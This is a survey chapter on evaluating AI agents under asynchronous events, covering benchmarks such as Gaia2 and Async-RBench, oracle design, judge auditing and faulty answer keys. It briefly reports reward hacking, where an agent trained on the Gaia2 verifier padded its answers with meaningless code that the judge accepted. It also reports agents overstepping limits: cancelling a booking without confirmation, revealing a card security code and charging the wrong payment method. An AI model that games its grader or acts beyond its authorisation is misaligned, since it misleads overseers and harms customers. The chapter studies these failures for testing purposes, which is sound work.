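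A notification policy determines which events the agent is told about without having to check. At the low setting, the agent is notified only of the user's messages. The medium setting adds emails, other messages and calendar events, and the high setting includes everything. The standard scaffold inserts waiting notifications into the model's context at the start of each step, so an email that arrives while the model is generating a reply reaches it one step later. At the low setting, Dana's email arrives in the inbox without a notification, so an assistant that misses it may be poor at checking for replies. An assistant that misses it at the medium setting has ignored something in its context.

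*ARE* describes the environment as deterministic for a given starting state and random seed. Whole runs can still differ because the agent's choices and response times can vary. If the agent responds faster or slower, an event with an absolute trigger can arrive at a different step of its work.

### Gaia2

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,120 scenarios, built with the platform and set on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. People wrote 800 of the scenarios, 160 for each of five capabilities. Execution scenarios need many changes in the right order, and Search scenarios need facts from several apps. In Ambiguity scenarios, the request is contradictory, impossible or open to several readings. Adaptability scenarios include events that follow from the agent's own actions, such as a reply to its email, and Time scenarios require the agent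 to act at the right moment. The other 320 scenarios reuse a 160-scenario subset twice, once with added noise and once with other agents in place of the apps. A verifier compares the agent's state-changing actions with those that annotators specified.

One Adaptability scenario resembles the Dana example. The user wants to view a property with a friend, Kaida, and asks the agent to reschedule if she suggests another time. Because the user mentions this possible reply in advance, the scenario measures capability more than propensity.

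Gaia2 scores can separate systems that look similar on static tasks. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, tested AutoAgents, which sets up a team of sub-agents before work starts and keeps it fixed. Run with three different models, AutoAgents passed 47 to 59% of Search scenarios but no Adaptability scenarios. The same models in a simple loop, choosing one action at a time, passed 22 to 38% of the Adaptability scenarios. The comparison uses only 32 scenarios per capability, but a drop to zero with all three models is unlikely to be chance.

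In the noise condition, each tool call has a 10% chance of failing by default, some tools have altered names or parameters, and about ten irrelevant events, such as emails from other people, occur per minute. An agent that makes 20 calls has an 88% chance of meeting at least one failure (1 − 0.9²⁰). GPT-5 with high reasoning passed 35.4% of the noisy scenarios, compared with an average of 48.2% across the five original capabilities. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 27.7%, compared with an average of 37.6%. These comparisons are rough because the noisy scenarios come from the smaller subset. Like ReliabilityBench's medium perturbation, the condition combines several changes, so their separate effects can't be worked out from the overall pass rates. A tester interested in the room-booking timeout would learn more by causing one failure at a chosen point.

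### When thinking uses up the clock

In one Time scenario, the user asks the agent to message several colleagues about who will order a cab, and to order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes. The agent must act within a set window around the right time, and no Time scenario lasts more than five minutes. GPT-5's scores on these scenarios fell as it reasoned more, while its scores on Execution rose:

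| GPT-5 reasoning setting | Execution | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

To separate speed from judgement, Froger and colleagues reran the Time scenarios with every action taking one simulated second, however long the model had really taken. Scores rose from 0% to 34.4% for GPT-5 (high) and from 8.1% to 26.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-5 therefore scored 0% in the original run mostly because it responded too slowly on the servers of the time, even though its plans were often good enough.

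The relevant score depends on the deadlines in real use. Dana would hardly notice if the assistant took four minutes to answer, so the one-second version is the better guide for most scheduling work. The other score is more relevant for an agent that controls a live auction. Even 34.4% may underestimate the model's judgement, because some scenarios call for several actions within a narrow window and the standard scaffold makes one tool call at a time. Froger and colleagues also tried a scaffold with parallel calls, which saved time and tokens but didn't raise performance. They interpret this as evidence that the limits lie in the models.

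These results are for 2025 models. GPT-5 (high) was still first on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* in June 2026, but all 16 entries date from September 2025, so the ranking doesn't show how the frontier models of late 2026 perform. The most recent scores come from Feng and colleagues, who tested smaller, faster models in October 2026. In a simple loop, Gemini 3 Flash passed 25.0% of the Time scenarios and DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 28.1%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 37.5% when its sub-agents could pause and ask a coordinating model to revise their instructions. Each scenario accounts for about three percentage points in these scores, and an overall score from this subset isn't comparable with the leaderboard's.

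Long scenarios need a clock that can skip ahead. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from Apple whose clock runs in real time while the agent is busy and jumps to the next event when nothing is happening, so a month-long scenario takes hours. The agent's own scheduled jobs, such as a nightly tidying of its memory, go on the same timeline as the tester's events. To check whether the platform distorts results, Jung and colleagues ran 50 Gaia2 scenarios seven times each on both their platform and the original software. Every scheduled event arrived on time, and results differed between the two systems about as often as between repeated runs on the same system. The check used only one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but it suggests that skipping idle time does little harm.

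### Who supplies the user's turns?

The user's messages are events too, and a tester can produce them in several ways. The simplest is a fixed script, which costs almost nothing and sends the same words in every run, so any difference between runs comes from the agent or its environment. But a script can't respond to what the agent says, so if the agent asks "Which Dana do you mean?" and the next scripted line is "Yes, go ahead", the rest of the run is meaningless. Scripts suit short exchanges and events that don't depend on the agent's replies, such as the duplicate email.

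Rules let the next turn depend on the state of the run. Software developers often write such rules in a given/when/then form. *A Behaviour-Driven Approach for Testing Requirements via User and System Stories* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff, 2023) uses this form to test agent programs. In its example, a search-and-rescue drone receives a new area to explore. Given that the drone is idle, it should set off at once, but given that it is already exploring, it should add the area to its queue. The same form can produce a user's turn: given that the assistant has found a free room, when it asks for confirmation, then the user agrees. Rules are as repeatable as a script if the agent behaves the same way, and they can supply different turns if it behaves differently. However, somebody has to foresee each branch and write the words for it.

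*Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) extends the rule-driven approach. It models a robot and its surroundings as interacting agents that follow rules. Additional "verification agents" send these agents beliefs, such as a new fact about the world. The beliefs trigger plans, which can trigger further plans. The tester chooses the beliefs, and the model generates the resulting sequence of events.

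A simulated user is a language model given a goal and some background facts. It can say which Dana it means, change its mind, or answer vaguely without the tester scripting those turns. However, it adds a second source of random variation, and it can forget its goal or reveal information too early, so some apparent agent failures are actually the simulator's. It may also behave differently from real users. For the scheduling assistant, a reasonable combination is a fixed opening request, rules for the emails and the timeout, and a simulated user only for clarifying questions. This keeps the events under test repeatable and limits how much is improvised.

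### Covering the possible orders

In the running example, the request comes first and the duplicate can't precede the original email. If the timeout can happen at any point after the request, it can come before, between or after the two emails, so three scenarios cover every order. Without such constraints, ten events can happen in 10! = 3,628,800 orders.

Testers need far fewer scenarios if a fault depends on the order of only a few events. For faults that need two events in a certain order, two scenarios are enough, one with the ten events in any order and one with that order reversed, so that every pair appears both ways round. For faults that need three, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered triples to cover. A single order of the ten events contains 120 of them, one for each set of three events, so testers need at least six orders.

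Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST call a set of orders a sequence covering array if every ordered selection of a given number of events appears in at least one of them, with other events allowed in between. For triples of ten events, such an array needs at most 30 orders. Each ordered triple appears in a sixth of all possible orders, so at least one order must cover a sixth or more of the triples that remain. Choosing such an order each time reduces the number of uncovered triples from 720 to at most 600, then 500, then 416, and to zero after 30 choices. A good search can find smaller arrays.

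With four events, six orders are enough. Suppose that during a run Dana proposes 4 pm (D), the user asks to include Sam (S), a room closes for repairs (R), and a client cancels a call that was in the user's calendar (C). These six orders include every arrangement of every three events exactly once:

- C, D, S, R
- D, C, R, S
- S, D, R, C
- S, C, R, D
- R, D, S, C
- R, C, S, D

Testing all 24 orders would take four times as many runs. Like the pairwise designs for stimuli, the smaller set may miss some faults, in this case those that need all four events in one particular order.

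The method is harder to use when one event must follow another. Many orders are then impossible, including the reversal of any valid order, so the tester has to search for an array among the orders that remain. An array also doesn't account for the gaps between events or the agent's own actions. For example, Dana's email may arrive before the room closes in two runs, but in one of them the assistant has already booked that room. The tester can treat "the assistant books a room" as another event and attach triggers to it, although the assistant may never book one.

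### Counting the paths through an agent program

The agent's choices multiply the possibilities further. This is easy to see in belief-desire-intention agents, an older kind of program that follows written plans, because their choices can be counted. Rodriguez and colleagues describe such an agent as having beliefs about the world, goals, and a set of plans. Each plan handles a certain event and has a context condition that determines whether it applies in the current situation. A plan's steps may create further goals, which need plans of their own.

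Michael Winikoff and Stephen Cranefield studied how many paths programs of this kind have. A small example shows why the number matters. Suppose each goal has two plans, the agent may try them in either order, and it tries the other if the first fails. If each plan can succeed in s ways and fail in f ways, the goal can succeed in S ways and fail in F ways:

S = 2s + 2fs and F = 2f².

A plan at the lowest level is a single action that either works or doesn't, so s = f = 1, which gives S = 4 and F = 2. A plan at a higher level has two subgoals and must achieve both, in order. It succeeds if both do, and it fails if the first fails or if the second fails after the first has succeeded:

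s = S² and f = F + SF,

where S and F now belong to the subgoals. For a goal one level up, this gives S = 352 and F = 200. One level above that, there are about 17.5 billion ways to succeed and 10 billion ways to fail, in a program with just 21 goals and 42 plans. If no action could fail, the same program would have only 128 paths. Nearly all the growth comes from recovering after failures, and tool timeouts put an agent on exactly those paths.

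No suite can run billions of paths, so testers have to choose what to cover. Rodriguez and colleagues' framework can test parts of the program separately. One test checks that a sweeping search plan applies when the drone's stored beliefs mark an area as high priority, and another checks when the goal of exploring counts as achieved. The researchers also make small deliberate changes to the program to check whether the tests detect them. These methods work because the goals and conditions are written in the code. An agent built on a language model usually has no written set of plans to test separately.

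### Mining a workflow from conversations

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* reconstructs something similar using AgentEval, a tool that can only send messages to an agent and read the replies. AgentEval first explores the agent, usually in 12 conversations of up to six turns each. In the first four, it asks what the agent can do, completes two ordinary tasks, and repeats an earlier request to check consistency. After that, a language model chooses behaviour to explore that the conversations haven't yet covered.

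AgentEval writes functional tests directly from these conversations. Each test replays a task the agent completed and fails if the agent now skips a step or states a different value, such as a new price. If the agent originally stated a wrong value, the test treats that value as correct.

For boundary tests, AgentEval builds a graph. A language model labels each reply with an activity, such as "request confirmation", and gives replies with the same function the same label. Each activity becomes a node, and an arrow joins two activities if the second directly followed the first in any conversation. For each node, AgentEval then writes tests that replay the conversation up to that point and change one step. For the scheduling assistant, the graph might run from "offer a room" to "request confirmation" to "report the booking". A boundary test could have the user withdraw when the assistant requests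 confirmation, and pass only if no booking follows. A simulated user runs each test, and a judge reads the conversation and decides the result.

The paper tested four customer-service agents from τ³-bench, the latest version of τ-bench, with five repetitions. With up to 50 boundary tests per agent, the graph-based tests covered an average of 38.8 to 46.0 distinct boundaries. Tests that a model wrote from the same conversations without the graph covered 36.2 to 39.0. The gain from using the graph was largest for the airline agent (9.6 more boundaries) and negligible for the telecom agent (0.6, well within the variation between repetitions).

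Tests that covered more boundaries did not clearly find more faults. With the graph-based tests, a human confirmed a fault in an average of 8.6 runs per repetition across the four agents. The average was 7.8 for tests that changed a randomly chosen turn, which covered the fewest boundaries, and 6.4 for tests written without the graph. These counts are small and may include the same fault more than once, so we can't tell from them which method is best. But they suggest that counting distinct boundaries is a weak substitute for counting faults when evaluating a test generator.

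The faults were serious. The airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation, giving the test customer no chance to withdraw the request. The banking agent read out a debit card's stored security code to someone who had given the wrong one. The paper reports a false-alarm rate of 3 to 7% in the boundary tests, but that figure relies on an auditing model with access to the agents' code. Of 81 boundary failures that this model attributed to the agent, a human confirmed only 43. Counting the other 38 as false alarms would roughly double the rate.

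The paper also reports tests on agents with planted faults. AgentEval detected an average of 28 of the 32 faults that changed a rule in the agent's policy, but only 17 of the 29 that made a tool return or write wrong data. When a tool was faulty, the agent sometimes worked out the right value from context, or noticed the problem and passed the customer to a human. If a tool changed a refund without affecting the agent's replies, nobody could detect the change from the conversation alone.

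## How is each response judged right or wrong?

The errors an oracle can catch depend on what it compares. For example, a database query would find an incorrect refund that the conversation alone wouldn't show. Any oracle can fail a correct response (a false rejection) or pass a bad one (a false acceptance). Making an oracle stricter usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

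### Five kinds of oracle

Testers mostly use five kinds of oracle, which run roughly from strictest to loosest:

- A final-state check compares the records at the end of a run with one expected set of records, as τ-bench does.
- A reference action list contains the state-changing actions of a correct run, such as sending an email or creating a calendar entry. The agent may search and read as much as it likes.
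- Milestones are things that must happen during the run, and minefields are things that must not. The terms come from ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tool use.
- A rule over time restricts the order of actions.
- A judge reads the trajectory and marks it against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria.

Each kind would make mistakes of both types with the scheduling assistant:

| Oracle | Example | Correct response it rejects | Bad response it misses |
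|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | The records show a 4 pm meeting with Dana in Room A | Books Room B, which is just as good | Gets the records right but tells the user the meeting is at 3 pm |
| Reference action list | Edit the calendar entry, book a room, reply to Dana once | Deletes the 3 pm entry and creates a new one at 4 pm | Searches a colleague's private emails for news of a free room |
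| Milestones and minefields | Must search for rooms after Dana's email, must not delete other people's bookings | Uses a list of free rooms it fetched a minute earlier | Invites the whole department |
| Rule over time | Never book before confirming with the user | Books at once because the user said "take any time Dana suggests" | Asks about 4 pm, gets a yes, and books 5 pm |
| Judge with a rubric | "The assistant handled the duplicate email sensibly" | Ignores the duplicate without comment, which the judge marks as an oversight | Replies twice, then writes a confident summary that the judge accepts |

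A tester can fix some of these mistakes by making the oracle more precise. If aₜ is the agent's action or the user's message at step t, and x stands for the details of the meeting, the rule over time becomes:

if aₜ = book(x), then aₛ = confirm(x) for some s < t.

This version catches the 5 pm booking because the user confirmed a different x. But an assistant that never books anything also satisfies it, so the tester needs a second oracle to check that the meeting exists.

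A final-state check can also pass an agent that did nothing. If the right response is to leave the records alone, an agent that crashes leaves them in the expected state. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, changed the scoring to count empty and malformed outputs as failures. The scores of small models such as Qwen3.5-4B dropped substantially, which means the original scoring had overstated their performance.

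The order from strict to loose is only approximate. If the assistant puts the meeting on the wrong day and then corrects it, a final-state check passes the run, but a reference action list fails it because of the extra action. Froger and colleagues see an advantage in their action-based verifier's ability to distinguish such a run from one that was right the first time. Whether the run deserves to fail depends on whether the wrong entry did harm, such as sending Dana an invitation for the wrong day, or was corrected before anyone saw it.

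### The Gaia2 verifier

Exact comparison works for values such as an email's ID, but a good reply can be worded in many ways. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, give this as a reason for using judges, whose consistency and possible bias then need monitoring. The Gaia2 verifier limits the judge's role by combining the judge with a reference list of actions.

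The verifier first counts how often the agent used each state-changing tool. An assistant that replies to both copies of Dana's email fails here if the reference contains only one reply. The verifier then goes through the reference actions in the order set by the scenario's event graph and tries to match each one to an action by the agent. It makes four checks:

1. Consistency. The two actions must use the same tool. Fixed values, such as the ID of the email being answered, must be identical, and a judge decides whether free text is equivalent.
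2. Causality. If a reference action depends on earlier ones, the agent must have done those first. Independent actions can come in any order.
3. Timing. If the scenario sets a delay, the agent must act between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after the right moment.
4. Completeness. Every reference action must have a match.

Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 trajectories that people had labelled as successes or failures. For comparison, they gave a judge all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt. Both systems used Llama 3.3 70B.

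| | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2 verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |

Precision is the share of the runs passed by the judge that had really succeeded, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge passed. Nearly half of the runs that the judge passed had therefore failed. The three figures imply that about 31% of the runs succeeded, while the judge's verdicts alone would have given a success rate of about 48%.

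This is good evidence that breaking a verdict into small checks works better than asking one model for an overall judgement. It is weaker evidence that the verifier judges unusual solutions fairly, because the labels recorded the verdict the verifier was supposed to give. The verifier treats no two state-changing actions as equivalent, so an agent that sends a message through the Messages app fails if the reference uses the Chats app. The scenario's author has to prevent this by making the user's preferences clear in the request.

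The judge inside the verifier could also be manipulated. When Froger and colleagues used an early version to reward an agent during training, the agent learned to fill its answers with long strings of meaningless code, which the judge accepted. This happened in Search scenarios, where the final message is the only state-changing action, so the verifier has little else to check. They stopped it by adding a check on the message's style. An oracle that is accurate for ordinary agents may therefore fail for an agent trained with that oracle as its reward.

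In scenarios with several turns, the verifier runs after each turn, and the next events occur only if the agent has passed so far. This saves computing time, but a run that fails early doesn't test the agent's response to the later events.

### Async-RBench and the event response contract

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) scores the response to one event separately from the success of the whole task. A main agent divides each task among subagents, which work at the same time in separate workspaces and return results while the main agent is still working. A result may correct earlier work, be out of date, conflict with another result, repeat one that has already arrived, be incomplete, report a failure, change the scope of the task, or arrive late when computing resources are short. The benchmark has 25 tasks for each of these eight situations, adapted from five existing benchmarks.

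A controller holds each result until the task reaches a chosen state, such as when the main agent has received an earlier result or created a certain file. It adds at most one new result to each call to the main agent, which by default can then respond up to four times before the next result arrives. If the task doesn't reach that state within a maximum wait, the controller releases the result anyway and logs that it did so.

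The evaluator has a hidden event response contract for each event, with five parts:

- Change (C): what the agent must update because of the event.
- Preserve (R): valid work that it must keep.
- Avoid (F): changes that it must not make.
- Re-verify (V): checks that it must do or repeat.
- Outcome (O): what must be true at the end of the run.

Each part contains one or more scoring points and gets a weighted average between 0 and 1. The process score P is the average of the first four parts, leaving out any that don't apply, and the outcome score Q is the score for the fifth. The Dynamic Replanning Score for one event is

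DRS = 100 × (P + Q) / 2.

In one published example, a run by GPT-5.6 Terra, the team had to write a research proposal about image generation. A late result added requirements on efficiency, speed and memory use. The main agent added these to the proposal (C = 1) and kept the original research goals (R = 1). The contract prohibited nothing, so F did not apply. The agent never properly checked the revised proposal (V = 0), which gives P = (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3. The final proposal met every outcome requirement (Q = 1), so an oracle that looked only at the proposal would have given full marks. With P included, the score is 100 × (2/3 + 1)/2 ≈ 83.3.

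Zeng and colleagues tested whether the score measures responses to the event by comparing three kinds of continuation from the same starting point. A program written to satisfy the contract scored 96.4 to 98.8, so the contracts can be satisfied. Three agents responding freely scored 19.2 to 39.7. When the same models continued without seeing the new result, they scored 3.7 to 16.1. They still earned some points because an agent can preserve valid work by accident, without knowing about the event.

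### A contract for Dana's duplicate email

For the scheduling assistant, the controller could hold back the second copy of Dana's email until the assistant has moved the meeting to 4 pm, booked a room and replied to Dana. The table gives a possible contract, with equal weights within each part, and shows how an assistant that replies to Dana again without comparing the emails would score.

| Part | Requirement | Score |
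|---|---|---|
| Change | None | not applicable |
| Preserve | The 4 pm entry and its room stay as they are | 1 |
| Avoid | No second reply to Dana, no second room booking | 1/2 |
| Re-verify | Compare the second email with the first | 0 |
| Outcome | One meeting with one room, one reply in Dana's inbox | 1/2 |

This assistant has P = (1 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 1/2 and Q = 1/2, so its score is 50. An assistant that leaves the second email unopened and does nothing more scores 83.3, the same as in the research-proposal example, losing points because the email might have said 5 pm. Re-verification is the hardest to score fairly. If both emails are already in the assistant's context, it can compare them without a tool call, so a careful assistant would lose points under a contract that requires a recorded check. The variant in which the second email proposes 5 pm would give better evidence.

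A score of 50 may seem generous for an assistant that made the exact error the scenario was designed to detect. The gate that Cao and colleagues applied to τ-bench reduces the score to zero after a single violation. Partial credit is more useful to a developer trying to find which part of the response went wrong, while the gate is better for deciding whether to release an assistant when users would not tolerate the violation.

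### Results for nine agents

Zeng and colleagues ran nine agents three times on each of the 200 tasks. They also tested batched delivery, in which the main agent receives all results together after the subagents finish. The table shows each agent's DRS, its average DRS in two of the eight situations, and its success rate on whole tasks.

| Agent | DRS | Repeated reports | Subagent failures | Success, batched | Success, asynchronous |
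|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.1 | 15.5 | 35.8 | 42.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.7 | 18.5 | 16.2 | 41.3% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 38.2 | 12.6 | 6.9 | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| GLM5.3 Flash | 33.4 | 11.6 | 5.0 | 25.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.1 | 4.2 | 14.9 | 40.2% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.6 | 2.7 | 16.8 | 35.7% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 29.8 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 19.7% | 17.0% |
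| Kimi K2.5 | 26.1 | 3.1 | 8.5 | 23.2% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash High | 19.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 18.3% | 12.3% |

The ranking depends on what the oracle measures. Qwen3.7 Plus came third on DRS but seventh on success with asynchronous delivery, while DeepSeek V4 Pro came sixth on DRS and third on success. The table doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, so 45.1 may not be the best that agents can do.

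Agents scored lowest on repeated reports, with an average of 8.6, followed by subagent failures with 12.2. They averaged 57.5 on changes of scope and 60.7 on slow results. An agent that ends the run before the event arrives gets zero for it, so the low average for repeated reports doesn't show that agents nearly always act twice on a duplicate. A scheduling assistant that finished its work correctly before the second email came would score 0, while one that answered Dana twice would score 50. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the rule mixes early endings with bad responses. It could affect repeated reports particularly strongly, since an agent may consider its work finished once it has used the original report.

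All nine agents succeeded less often with asynchronous delivery than with batched delivery, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points. Their average success rate fell from 29.7% to 26.0%. The subagents ran afresh in each condition and could produce different results, which may explain part of the difference for any one agent. Still, a drop for all nine would be surprising if timing made no difference. In one run, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still had plans that the task needed, and the shutdown cancelled that subagent. With batched delivery, the same model received all the plans and passed.

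Zeng and colleagues also told three of the agents to rebuild their remaining plan after every result. This raised DRS by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and increased the number of model calls by 7.5 to 10.2%. They did not report whether the agents followed the instruction, so it is unclear whether rebuilding the plan helps little or the agents rarely did it.

### Checking the judge

The usual way to check an oracle is to compare its verdicts with people's on a sample of runs, and the choice of sample determines which mistakes the check can find. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 runs that benchmarks had recorded as failures, so it could find false rejections but not false acceptances. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) used 200 cases, one meant to be valid and one meant to be invalid from each task, and hid the expected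 answers from the human reviewers. The oracle made two false acceptances and two false rejections, a rate of about 2% for each type of error.

Even a 2% false acceptance rate can distort the measured success rate if the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of runs, and the oracle passes 98% of those successes and 2% of the failures. The measured success rate is then 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.8%, and more than a quarter of the runs that pass are actually failures.

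A second method makes controlled changes to what the judge reads. This is metamorphic testing with the judge as the system under test. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, have an AI agent design these changes for each judge, because the same change can have opposite effects on different criteria. For example, adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage. In one of their tests, a neutral text about a neighbourhood energy programme gains a sentence that belittles the residents without swearing. A toxicity judge should not give the new version a lower score:

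s(new) ≥ s(original) − ε,

where ε allows for random variation.

The generated tests need checking too. Ludwick and Hsiao used a panel of GPT-5.2 verdicts, with no human review, to decide whether each type of change suits the judge's criterion, whether the new text really makes that change, and whether the expected relation holds for it. Of 133 proposed types of change across five judges, 77 passed, and 31 of those exposed at least one fault. Some of the 31 may be chance results, because one failing case was enough for a type to be counted and each judge scored each text only once.

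There is better evidence that the tests measure something useful for faithfulness, which is whether a summary agrees with its source. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judge models by the share of tests they passed, and again by how well their scores separated summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The rank correlation was 0.852, where 1 means the same order. For an older testing tool with a fixed set of changes, it was 0.100. This result covers only faithfulness, and the judges read short texts rather than long trajectories.

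A tester could apply the method to a judge of the scheduling assistant. The tester takes a trajectory in which the assistant replies to Dana once and adds a second reply. The score for handling duplicates should fall. If the tester makes the final summary sound more confident without changing its claims or the assistant's actions, the score should stay the same. If it rises, the judge is rewarding the summary's tone.

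Ordinary test code can also miss errors. *Veritas* (2026) altered reference solutions for tasks in Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, and ran the official tests on 133 altered versions. The tests accepted 44. Fifteen of those had the same effect as the reference solution, so the tests were right to accept them. The other 29 suggest gaps in what the tests check.

### When the answer key is wrong

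An oracle that applies its answer key perfectly can still give the wrong verdict if the key is wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a τ-bench task in which an airline customer complains about a delayed flight. The policy allows the agent to issue a compensation certificate only after changing or cancelling the reservation, and this customer wants neither. The agent should therefore issue nothing, but the answer key requires a $150 certificate, so an agent must break the policy to pass. In one of the shop tasks, the answer key includes exchanging an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different option.

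Tasks whose answer key breaks the policy also complicate the study of corrupt successes, because every pass on them is a corrupt success and the benchmark is at fault as well as the agent.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some had wrong passenger details or contradicted the policy. Others were ambiguous, or referred to past dates that made the requested action impossible. Rabanser and colleagues excluded all 24 from their main results. The table compares averages calculated from two of Princeton's *Benchmark* pages, one for the original tasks and one for the remaining 26. Each page lists 13 agents, apparently the same ones.

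| | All 50 tasks | 26 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Lowest and highest | 21.3%, 58.8% | 32.1%, 83.1% |
| Average calibration score | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Average outcome consistency | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The average success rate rose by almost 18 percentage points without any change to the agents. The two averages imply that the agents passed only about 25% of the faulty tasks. The gap between the best and worst agents also widened, from 37.5 to 51 points, because the faulty tasks had lowered strong agents' scores more than weak agents' scores.

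Calibration measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. It improved once the key was corrected, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key marks it wrong. Average outcome consistency did not change. This measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task, so an agent that fails every time against a wrong key is still perfectly consistent. A faulty key can therefore distort some measures badly and barely affect others.

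Average scores also rose on all five benchmarks examined in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) after it removed the tasks its audit had flagged. These increases do not by themselves prove that the removed tasks were faulty, since removing difficult but sound tasks would also raise the average. The direct evidence comes from reading the tasks and finding errors like the $150 certificate. Repairing faulty tasks is better than removing them because it preserves the benchmark's range of situations. *J-tau* repaired its faulty tasks, and strong models scored substantially higher after the repairs. The newest version of τ-bench also has corrected task sets, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

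*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports similar faults to τ-bench's in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 28 tasks, roughly a third of the benchmark, needed repair. In 57% of those, the checks did not match the instructions. One task asked agents to speed up a database query, but its checker also required the database file to remain identical byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned. Another 43% had problems because something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since its release. Testers therefore have to recheck the answer key over time, even if it was right at the start.

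Testers can find many of these faults before they test any agent. They can run a reference solution, which should pass, and an agent that does nothing, which should fail unless inaction is correct. They can then try a different but equally good solution and several deliberately bad ones, as Zeng and colleagues did for Async-RBench. For the scheduling assistant, that could mean a run that books another suitable room and a run that replies to Dana twice. Reading the trajectories of failed runs is still worthwhile, because these checks only cover mistakes that testers have thought of. A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show how serious a failure was. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a τ-bench run in which an agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method of a customer with a $1,000 budget. That run gets the same score as one in which the agent gave up without charging anything.

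## Does what happened earlier change how an agent responds?

The scheduling assistant may receive Dana's email proposing 4 pm as its first message of the day or after handling forty other requests. The email, the calendar and the list of free rooms can be identical in both cases. If the assistant still responds differently, the difference comes from its history, which for a language model is mainly the text of earlier messages, tool calls and results.

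A tester can check for this by holding the current event fixed and varying what came before it. Let h be the trajectory so far, s the state of the environment, e the event and r the agent's response. The question is whether

P(r | h₁, s, e) = P(r | h₂, s, e).

These are distributions, so the tester needs several runs with each history. The state s must be the same for each history, since an agent that finds different rooms free is responding to a different situation. The tester must also decide in advance whether the history should matter. The second copy of Dana's email needs no reply only because the assistant has answered the first, so an assistant that ignored its history would get this case wrong.

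### Four effects and their controls

Histories can differ in the order of their events, their length, whether the user's goal changed, and whether they contain a precedent (an earlier act that suggests what is allowed). Many experiments change several of these at once. The table gives a control for each, with the room-booking timeout as the fixed event.

| Effect | History before the timeout | Control |
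|---|---|---|
| Order | Dana proposes 4 pm, then Sam asks to join | Sam asks to join, then Dana proposes 4 pm |
| Accumulated length | Forty unrelated requests that leave the calendar and rooms unchanged | No earlier requests |
| Changed goal | The user asks for 3 pm, then changes it to 4 pm | The user asks for 4 pm at the start, then sends a message that changes nothing |
| Precedent | The assistant deletes a colleague's booking and the user approves | The colleague cancels the booking and the user approves |

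The message that changes nothing controls for length, since a change of mind also makes the conversation longer. In the precedent control, the booking disappears in both histories, so the same rooms are free in each.

### Requests revealed over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split each of 600 complete requests into pieces. One request asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and a simulated user supplies the other facts one message at a time. The study tested 15 models, with ten conversations for each request and condition.

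Models scored 39% lower on average when a request arrived in pieces rather than whole. When they got all the pieces in one bulleted list, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Stronger models lost about as much as weaker ones, with a drop of 38% for GPT-4.1 and 37% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the loss came from less consistent results, and the best runs were only 16% worse.

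A follow-up with two of the models comes closest to holding the current event fixed. After giving information in pieces over a conversation, the user restated all of it in one final message. The table shows average scores on four of the six types of task.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request, all at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
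| One piece at a time, then everything restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Everything so far restated at each turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o scored 90.9 when a message with all the information opened the conversation, but 76.6 when such a message came at the end of one. The earlier turns lowered its score by 14 points even though they contained nothing false from the user. They also gave the model extra chances, because the conversation ended as soon as any answer was right.

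Accumulated length is unlikely to be the main cause, because splitting a request into two pieces was enough to produce the effect. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to attempt full answers too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong answers. In a manual check, mistakes by the software simulating the user put the model at a disadvantage in less than 2% of conversations.

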